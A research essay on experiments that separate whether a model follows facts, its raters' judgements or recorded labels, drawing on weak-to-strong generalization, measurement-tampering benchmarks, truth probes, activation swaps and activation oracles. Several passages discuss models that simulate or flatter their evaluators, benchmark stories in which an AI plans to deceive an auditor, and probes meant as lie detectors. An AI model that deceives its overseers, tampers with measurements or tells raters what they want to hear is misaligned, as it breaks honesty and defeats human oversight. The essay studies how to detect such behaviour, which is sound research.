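Researchers could train a model only on questions where fact, judgement and label agree, then test it on questions where they conflict. This measures which of the three the model tends to follow when its training data don't distinguish between them, the situation in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback. Such a model has never seen its raters make a mistake, so it can repeat their mistakes only if it learned about them elsewhere. Pretraining text may well contain lay people's mistakes about ibuprofen, but it won't describe one company's faulty program. This version can therefore compare facts with judgements but is of little use for testing reliance on labels.

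Alternatively, researchers could train separate copies of the model on data with conflicts in 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent of the items. This measures how many of the raters' mistakes the model needs to see before it makes the same ones about medicines that weren't in its training data. In the earlier example, learnable errors in 5 percent of 10,000 items gave an ideal learner overwhelming evidence for following the raters, but a real model may need many more. For each copy, researchers also need to train a second copy on the same number of random errors. If both give the raters' wrong answers equally often, the first probably hasn't learned the raters' pattern and has just become less accurate.

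Suppose a model gives the rater's answer on 140 of 200 fact conflicts. The share and its 95 percent margin of error are

share = 140 / 200 = 0.70

margin = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.06

The model thus follows the raters 70 percent of the time, plus or minus about 6 points, which is clearly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the formula assumes the questions are independent. If there are 20 questions about each of ten medicines, and the model treats all the questions about a medicine alike, there are only ten independent observations and the margin is about 28 points. The calculation also covers only one trained model, and another training run might give a different result.

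Some of the 140 answers could be due to ignorance. If the model didn't know about ibuprofen and lithium before this training, its answer "safe" is poor evidence that it follows the raters. Researchers should ask the model the same questions before the training and drop the ones it gets wrong. If this removed 50 questions, and the trained model had given the raters' answer to 40 of them, it would have followed the raters on 100 of the remaining 150, or 67 percent.

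A test needs to show that the model's answers are accurate, not only that they depend on something the raters can't see. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding a reporter for giving different answers about situations that look identical to a person. A human simulator could earn this reward, without becoming any more accurate, by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

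### Replacing the raters and describing the labels

Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same questions with different raters, such as people who trust herbal remedies and people who distrust them. If the model follows the facts, both copies should give the same answers to new questions. If it follows the raters, the copies should differ where the raters do.

Raters who disagree are easy to find. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two AI judges with human annotators on Hindi-language tests of AI agents' behavior. The judges disagreed with the annotators on 27 and 44 percent of the fraud tests, and on 25 and 52 percent of the tests about leaking sensitive information. AI judges were generally more lenient than people, a pattern a model could learn.

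A model that behaves the same after its raters are replaced doesn't necessarily follow the facts. It might be unable to represent what either group of raters gets wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for a simple class of models that a student inherits only those errors of its supervisors that it can represent. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

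The two groups may also share a mistake, which swapping them can't reveal. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. They construct two possible truths without changing either supervisor's answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor under one truth and better under the other. Unlimited unlabelled data can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need some correct answers from another source.

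Another test gives the model different information about how people made the labels. After training, researchers could add a sentence to the prompt stating that the labels came from pharmacists, or from lay volunteers, or that the program now marks unbranded medicines as unsafe instead of branded ones. None of these statements affects how a medicine interacts with lithium, so a model that follows the facts should not change its answers. A model that follows raters should change its answers when the raters change, and one that follows labels should also respond to the new recording rule. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a related method when they taught a model about the biases of reward models.

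The model must not learn during training that pharmacists supplied the labels, because it would then have good reason to trust them more, even if it cared only about facts. The prompt must not show it a label for the test question either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather-reporting model that learns its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable model will change its answer to match the facts, ignoring the gauge and estimating the wind from other measurements.

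### A strong student with a weak supervisor

The best-known experiment on learning from a mistaken judge uses a small model as the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what might happen when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

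They first trained a small model on correct answers, then used its predictions on other questions as labels for a larger model. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor.

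| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including science, ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

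In the language and chess tasks, this design separates the facts from the supervisor's judgement but not the judgement from the labels, because the supervisor's predictions go into the training data unchanged. In the preference task, the "correct" answer is a person's choice, so the experiment compares that person's approval with a small model's guess about it. This task is the closest to how actual assistants are trained, and students recovered the least on it. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

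Students did copy some mistakes, as shown by their agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student must share its mistakes on at least 10 percent of questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

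Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is some evidence against the worry that greater ability by itself makes a model simulate its evaluator. But the students were pretrained on text written by people, not on the predictions of small models, and Burns and colleagues point out that a future model may find human mistakes much easier to imitate.

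They reduced copying further by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if it contradicts the label:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own firm answer

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. This shows that the information was available to the student, but not that learning favours facts by default, because the extra term reinforces the student's existing predictions and would also reinforce those that were confidently wrong.

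The students might also have seen the correct answers during pretraining. To examine this, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label pictures for newer vision models that had never trained on labelled images. AlexNet was 56.6 percent accurate. One student trained on its labels reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels, so a student can outperform the model that labelled its data without having seen the correct labels before.

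Later work offers explanations that have little to do with a preference for truth. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which students surpass their supervisors when they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors. It also studies a simple case in which student and supervisor have the same capacity and training runs to completion, and examines the effect of the number of supervisor-labelled examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns that too much training makes the student fit its supervisor's errors. A model that follows the facts after a short training run might follow its raters after a longer one, so a crossed design should vary the length of training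 and the amount of data.

These explanations matter most for mistakes that follow a strong pattern. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data with systematic biases, such as a feature that happens to accompany one answer in the training data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could help if the student is less confident about the supervisor's mistakes, but the student may be just as confident in a mistake it has learned well as in a fact.

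### Training on easy questions

Burns and colleagues also studied *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trains only on easy questions and is then tested on hard ones. Raters seldom get easy questions wrong, so this setup resembles the version of the crossed design that leaves conflicts out of training.

They tested it on chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings depend on how well people solve them. They trained models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on hard ones rated 2000 or more. The models improved overall, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as before this training or slightly worse. In the language tasks, large models trained on easy questions often did well, though including harder questions generally raised accuracy.

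A model that fails a hard puzzle may be imitating weak players, or it may not know the best move. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it records only whether the move was correct. Researchers would also need to know which moves players rated 1200 choose in the hard puzzles. If training on easy puzzles made the model's wrong moves more like theirs, it might have learned to play like people who can solve only easy puzzles. If not, lack of ability would be a better explanation.

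### Measurements that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) separates the fact from what instruments record about it. One of its four datasets represents the diamond-in-the-vault scenario with short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still pass, because a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector's code has rigged the other two checks.

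The training data contain 5,000 *trusted* programs, whose measurements always match the facts, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive although the diamond is gone. The model is trained on the measurements, but no label marks the false ones. After training, it has to distinguish *real positives*, where the diamond is present, from *fake positives*, where it isn't.

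The score is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. A model that followed only the combined measurements would score 0.5, because the measurements are positive in both groups. The most successful approach trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, because failed tampering often produces such disagreement. The probe was then used to detect similar signs in cases where every measurement was positive. With one small model, this approach scored 0.93 on the diamond programs.

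Another dataset comes closer to simulating a human rater. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, then predicted what an auditor would find after looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's judgement and the "fact", which is its answer to whether the account really contains the money.

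On these stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. A probe that tracked only the facts or only the measurements would not do this. The probes must have picked up another feature that correlated with success in the trusted stories and with deception in the others. The same thing could happen in a crossed design, so a model that departs from the facts isn't necessarily following its raters or labels.

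A third dataset uses a program's correctness as the fact and its test results as the measurements. The trusted programs had at most four lines. No technique did better on this dataset than the simple methods used for comparison, perhaps because the models were poor at predicting the test results. Roger and colleagues built the discrepancies into all four datasets, so none came from a model tampering to get reward.

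### When all three links differ

A brief search found no experiment that covers every combination of fact, judgement and label. The nearest is a small test by Burns and colleagues on science questions. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's activations, and the supervisor was a similar classifier that used only part of that information. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

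| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's answers | The student improved little on the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes |
| Correct answers, with as many reversed at random as the supervisor got wrong | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| One supervisor's answers, with some reversed at random | The student was about as accurate as the supervisor |

In the last row, the supervisor's mistakes separate judgement from fact, and the random reversals separate label from judgement. The student reproduced the supervisor's mistakes but not the reversals. This result fits both a student that followed the supervisor's judgement and one that followed the labels, because the reversals had no pattern to learn. Reversing the labels by a learnable rule, such as whenever a question contains a number, would distinguish the two and complete the crossed design.

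### Mistakes that are too easy or too hard to learn

The rule used to plant errors may be much simpler than the patterns in real raters' mistakes. A model could easily learn that branded medicines are labelled "unsafe", yet fail to learn how an answer's confidence, length and familiarity together mislead a tired rater. The test could then exaggerate the model's tendency to follow raters.

Burns and colleagues found that how readily students learn errors depends heavily on the type of error. They created several sets of labels with the same error rate, for example by reversing the labels of the longest questions or random questions. Students picked up the errors on long questions much faster than a real weak model's mistakes. In an extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average gap recovered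 fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, so students learned almost nothing beyond what the supervisor could teach them.

Researchers could use real errors, such as those made by the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, instead of planting them. If they plant errors, they could choose a rule about as hard to learn as real mistakes. To match the difficulty, they could train a separate small model to predict which questions the raters will get wrong, then adjust the rule until its errors are equally predictable.

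Small models pose the opposite problem, because they may not represent raters well enough to follow them. A model that doesn't represent what lay people think about ibuprofen can't simulate their opinion, so its correct answer is weak evidence that it would resist simulating that opinion if it could. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who gave their opinions on three topics before and after reading online comments. Even with information about each person's background and personality, none of the models reliably predicted the initial opinions or how they changed.

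However, predicting a particular person's opinion is harder than predicting what most lay people think about a common medicine. Models can also learn about people's mistakes from examples. *ChatBench* (2025) used a model to simulate people answering questions with the help of a chatbot. At first the model made far fewer mistakes than real people do. After it was trained on people's real conversations about 237 questions, the correlation between its results and theirs rose by 22 to 26 points. A model that can't simulate its raters at the start of training may therefore learn to do so during training.

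Researchers can ask the model what a lay rater would say in each case where raters and facts disagree. If it predicts the raters' mistakes but still answers correctly itself, that is much better evidence that it follows the facts than correct answers alone. If it can't predict the mistakes, the result is less clear, because a model might imitate its raters in its answers and still fail when asked what they think. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model's simulator of human answers could be very difficult to use for any other prediction about people.

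## Testing by reading and changing internal representations

A model can represent the fact, the rater's judgement and the label for the same item at once, but its answer shows only which of them it used. Suppose two assistants both tell the woman with the sore back that ibuprofen is safe. The first has no information about how ibuprofen affects lithium. The second has that information but also predicts that a lay rater would prefer to read "safe", so it might answer correctly if a pharmacologist asked. Researchers may be able to tell the two apart by reading their activations.

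### One probe for each variable

The test starts from a crossed design, such as the questions about which medicines are safe to take with lithium. The fact (F), the raters' judgement (J) and the label the program recorded (L) can each be "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers take the same number of questions from each of the eight combinations. F then doesn't predict J or L, so a probe trained on F can't succeed by detecting J instead.

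Balancing discards a lot of data. Suppose raters get 5 percent of 10,000 questions wrong, and the recording rule changes 10 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong. Only 50 questions then have both a rater error and a changed answer. If half of those 50 are about safe medicines, the two rarest combinations have 25 questions each, and the whole balanced set has 8 × 25 = 200. To build a larger set, researchers would have to look for more questions that raters get wrong.

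They then train one probe for each variable on the activations at the end of the question, before the model begins to answer, and score every probe against all three variables on new questions. Raters and facts disagree on half of the balanced set, so a perfect fact probe matches the raters half the time. A fact probe that is 90 percent accurate may still partly track the raters' opinion. If all its mistakes fall on questions where raters and facts disagree, it matches the raters 60 percent of the time.

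The model's own answer is a fourth variable to check. If a model always follows its raters, a "judgement" probe may only detect the word the model is about to produce. Researchers can separate the judgement from the word by reversing some questions ("Is it dangerous to take...?"), so that the same judgement leads to the opposite word.

### Swapping one value

Probes show what the activations contain. Researchers can test what the model's answer depends on by copying part of its activations from one question into its processing of another that differs in only one variable.

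| What differs | First question | Second question | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Raters and labels: safe |
| Judgement | A thiazide, which raters think is safe | A prescription drug that raters know is dangerous with lithium | Facts and labels: unsafe |
| Label | Paracetamol | Paracetamol under a brand name | Facts and raters: safe |

Copying all the activations would prove little, because the model might simply answer as if the question were about the other medicine. Researchers should therefore copy only the value along the probe's direction:

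h′ = h + (w·g − w·h) w

Here h is the activation for ibuprofen, g is the activation for paracetamol, and w is the fact direction, scaled to length 1. If h has a value of −3 along w and g has a value of 2, the swap changes h's value to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. But if the judgement direction has a cosine of 0.5 with w, the swap also raises the judgement reading by 2.5, so researchers need to check the other readings afterwards.

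| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the fact swap changes the answer | The answer depends on the model's information about the fact |
| Only the judgement swap does | The model answers as its raters would |
| Only the label swap does | The model follows the recording rule |
| Fact and judgement swaps both do, but the fact swap stops working if researchers hold the later judgement reading fixed | The model uses facts to predict its raters, then follows the prediction |
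| Swaps along random directions work just as well | None of the three, because any disturbance changes the answer |
| No swap does | None of the three, because the probes may have found unused information or the swap may be in the wrong layer |

Reblitz-Richardson copied activations in a similar way in an experiment on moral judgement and refusal, but the experiment didn't separate facts from raters' opinions. The reading half of the test is older.

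### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues separated truth from a model's output by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 41 + 27 = 68 and accepts 41 + 27 = 78. He also thinks that the largest city in a region is its capital. They produced 96 of these models from 12 datasets and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

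On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that works there could be reading either. The two differ on Bob's questions, so the researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a false one. They also calculated how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

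The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers to his questions but graded against the correct answers. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
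| Best probe with labels | Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Best probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | Bob's hard questions | 15% |

In the second row, the probe scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of texts that gave opposite answers to the same question. In the last row, access to every question made the method worse, which is disappointing for a method meant to work without labels.

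The results depended heavily on the layer. When Bob replaced Alice, probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers along with the model. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95 percent of its best improvement over guessing. The results also depended on wording. In Mistral 7B, asking the questions in many different styles lowered the average recovery across methods from 63 to 41 percent. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct raised it to 61 percent.

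Probes trained on Bob's answers to his own questions failed to follow the model's output when applied to Alice's, which suggests that some information about Bob's opinion remained there too. This counts against an idea the researchers had considered before the experiments, that each character's knowledge might be readable only when that character was present.

Bob resembles a rater more than Darwin does, because training rewarded the model for giving Bob's answers. But the prompt names Bob, and the same training taught the model to give correct answers when the prompt names Alice. A model trained by mistaken raters isn't also taught the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a model could use a mechanism that never tracks truth, even on easy questions, and give different answers from an honest model only on questions nobody can check. The experiment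 also can't separate Bob's judgement from the labels, because every label on his questions matched his opinion.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research organisation where Mallen worked, tried to improve the probes by also requiring paraphrases of a statement to receive similar scores. The best settings scored 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the simple difference between average activations. The team described this work as largely unsuccessful. Later studies have tested probes on more kinds of falsehood and trained models to describe activations in words, but it is unclear what a successful reading means.

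### Calling a rater's opinion a belief

Suppose a judgement probe passes every check, the judgement swap changes the answer, and the state the probe reads marks ibuprofen as safe with lithium. The model may represent that lay raters think the combination is safe, or it may itself have a false belief that the combination is safe.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

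- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the readings respect logic, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, when it produces text.

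An internal state that follows lay raters' opinions could easily meet the standard of accuracy, because Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing accuracy on well-settled facts, and raters know most of those too.

Coherence is more revealing if the state follows the majority of raters. For example, three raters might judge whether each of two medicines is safe, and then whether both are.

| Rater | Ibuprofen is safe | Paracetamol is safe | Both are safe |
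|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts each of the two claims and rejects their combination. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A state that tracked majority opinion would show the same inconsistency, but one that tracked the facts, or a single consistent rater, would not. Researchers could look for this inconsistency wherever raters had judged combined claims as well as simple ones.

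Finding the same direction across subjects would not count against the idea that it represents raters' opinions. One direction could represent their opinions about both arithmetic, where they are nearly always right, and drug interactions, where they are often wrong.

Researchers can distinguish an opinion the model attributes to raters from a belief of its own by testing how the model uses the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation serves as a belief about umbrellas.

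The same approach would work for ibuprofen with two tasks. In one, the model chooses a painkiller for a simulated patient and succeeds if the patient's lithium level stays safe. In the other, it predicts which of two leaflets lay readers will find convincing. Researchers then reverse the state's reading for ibuprofen. If only the leaflet prediction changes, the model uses the state as information about readers. If the choice of painkiller also changes, the model uses the state as a belief about the drug too, and the original belief was false. The tasks need clear goals, because true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as a truthful one. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this makes it harder to test how a model uses its beliefs than how it uses, say, its representation of whether a noun is plural.

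### Information that is present but unused

Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, and can fail even if the model has it. For example, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the quirky models, using correct answers to Bob's own questions. It scored 0.862 at reading the correct answer from the last layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's questions, so the correct answer was still readable just before the model gave Bob's answer.

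They also changed the activations, by reflecting them across the average along a probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2 [ w·(h − μ) ] w

where μ is the average activation. A reading of 2 above the average thus became 2 below it. Reflection along the difference between average activations changed the models' answers much more than reflection along a direction found by logistic regression, although both kinds of probe had read the truth about equally well. A good reading was therefore a poor guide to what the answer depended on.

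The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes had transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the altered activations may have caused errors that built up through the remaining layers. The swap proposed above should cause fewer such errors, since it inserts a value the model produced for a real question.

### Variables that go together

Balancing removes the correlations that researchers have thought of, but others can remain. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the accuracy of early truth probes fell from more than 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the dataset included negated statements. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't prevent this.

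Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on text can help show whether wording alone explains the probe's accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a simple classifier of this kind on the words and short phrases in Marks and Tegmark's statements. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish words, which is no better than guessing. The truth probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on this transfer in the two LLaMA-2 models, so they must have used more than surface wording.

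The results were quite different when training used "larger than" and testing used "smaller than". The word classifier scored 0.00, and the probes scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger. The smaller model's probe therefore failed in almost the same way as a classifier with no information about numbers.

In the lithium example, this check shows that a probe that seems to detect the label may be detecting brand names instead. The faulty program records every brand-name medicine as unsafe, so a classifier that recognises brand names can predict the program's effect from the words alone. To find out which the probe detects, researchers could train a second copy of the model under the opposite rule, which records brand-name medicines as safe. The probed state should reverse between the copies if it represents the label, and stay the same if it represents brand names.

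### Directions that move

Fine-tuning can rotate a truth direction, as it did in Sturgeon and colleagues' models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also separate a model's representations of different kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic falsehoods did not transfer to those five types, and a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

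Probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types much better in pretrained models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training moved the sycophancy direction away from the rest. A truth probe may therefore fail when the answer a user would approve of is not the true one.

Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them, but this requires labelled examples of every type. Changing the form of the text can also reduce a probe's accuracy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's bare statements can perform poorly in conversations.

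Researchers should therefore repeat the three-probe procedure after each stage of training, using the same balanced questions, and compare the old and new probes. If both predict the facts, the original representation remains. If only the new one does, the model now represents the facts differently. If neither does, the model may have lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

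*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explores another remedy, aiming probes at the character the model has adopted. This might produce a more stable lie detector. But knowing that the model has adopted the character of a careful pharmacist would not show whether a claim it makes about lithium is true, or whether the model represents the claim as true.

### Whose labels trained the probe?

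Even a stable probe was trained on somebody's labels. If pharmacologists decided which medicines count as safe with lithium, the "fact" probe may detect what pharmacologists think. Researchers can't train a fourth probe to check this, because they would need a list of cases in which all pharmacologists are wrong, and the same objection would apply to whoever corrected the pharmacologists. Calling the probe a fact probe doesn't show that it detects facts. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* observes that some supposed deception probes are effectively lie detectors because of the labels they were trained on.

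Researchers might instead try asking about the activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with extra training. Researchers give it a prompt with placeholder tokens. They scale the activations they want to examine to the size of the oracle's own activations, then add them at the placeholder positions. They can then ask about the activations as they would about a text.

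The oracles learned from about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions given to the model, and in others it had to predict the words before or after the activations. The rest came from seven existing classification tasks, turned into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?". The oracle's use of "true" therefore depends partly on other people's labels, as a probe's does. If those people made predictable mistakes, an oracle could learn to give the answer they would have given, which would make it an evaluation simulator for activations.

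Oracles can nevertheless find information that the model doesn't state. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

An oracle could also get the right answer by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. In the lithium example, it might infer that the question mentioned ibuprofen and then answer as it would if asked directly. Its answer would not show how the model being studied had represented the claim.

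To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave an oracle that had never learned these facts the activations from a prompt containing only a name. In the open models, the oracle identified details such as a favourite food about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a model without oracle training. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it identified them 35 percent of the time. The oracle therefore gets some information from the activations that isn't in the prompt, but it is often wrong and didn't learn to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate and finds problems with part of their usual training data.

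*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model, instead of a separate oracle, to report information held in the model. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but it still has to learn from examples what counts as a good report.

### Facts that nobody has to judge

The best reply to the objection is to test on facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether 41 + 27 is 68. Five of the quirky datasets were arithmetic. On these, the best probe recovered 71 to 94 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, and 49 to 88 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. A program calculated the answers, so these probes can't have been detecting mistakes shared by human labellers.

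Ravfogel and colleagues go further and construct a whole world in which each subject has exactly one correct attribute. A small share of the training examples contain a random wrong one. A truth direction still forms, but the correct attribute is also the one that appears most often in the text, so the experiment can't separate "true" from "usually said". A stricter version would state the wrong attribute more often than the right one, but include evidence from which the model could work out the right one. For example, the text could describe invented medicines that most writers call safe, and include experimental results showing that some of them are poisonous.

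Such tests establish what a direction represents in arithmetic or in an invented pharmacy. To apply the result to real drugs, researchers need evidence that the model represents the concept the same way across domains, such as a single direction that works and passes the swap test in both settings. The objection remains, but it is now a question about generalisation that experiments can address.

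A second reply is that probes only need labels whose errors differ from the raters' errors, and these are easier to find than labels without errors. Mallen and colleagues make a similar point about methods for extracting knowledge, which can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources if they make different mistakes. A probe can also be more accurate than its labels. Suppose a fact probe trained on pharmacologists' verdicts disagrees with them about 40 medicines, and later blood tests support the probe on 30. If the probe tracked only the pharmacologists' opinion, we would not expect it to be right so often where they were wrong.

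### An interpretation that always fits

A related worry is that, with enough freedom in how we interpret a model's states, we can find an interpretation that makes them "true" whatever they represent. If an activation contains 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 items, provided their activations are affinely independent. A probe fitted to the 200 balanced questions could therefore match the facts, the raters' mistakes or coin flips perfectly on those questions.

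Success on the training questions is therefore uninformative, and researchers have to stop adjusting the probe before they test it on new questions. They should also compare the probe with random directions. Mallen and colleagues took random directions, chose the sign of each to better fit Alice's easy questions, and found that these directions fairly often separated true from false reasonably well on Bob's hard questions.

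The philosophical version of the worry is harder to remove. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam showed how to reinterpret "cat" as referring to cherries and "mat" as referring to trees, while "A cat is on a mat" stays true in the same circumstances. He does this by changing the meanings of all the words together. Someone interpreting a network could reinterpret its states in the same way. A reporter could work out what its raters would say about each question, then choose whichever interpretation of the states made that answer true. It would technically be translating the model's states, but it would give the answers it expected from the raters.

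Researchers can exclude this reporter by fixing one reading in advance for every question. The swap test also requires that reading to predict which answers will change when researchers alter a state. The fact, judgement and label readings predict different results from the same swaps, so researchers can choose between them without answering Putnam, who would object that "alter" and "predict" can be reinterpreted too. That problem applies to all language and gives no reason to prefer raters' opinions to facts as the content of a state.

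Experiments that swap internal representations can't distinguish between two interpretations of a model's concept if both predict the same result for every swap anyone can make. "Safe with lithium" and "safe with lithium according to an ideally informed pharmacologist" would be such a pair, though a patient relying on the answer would have no reason to care which one the model used.
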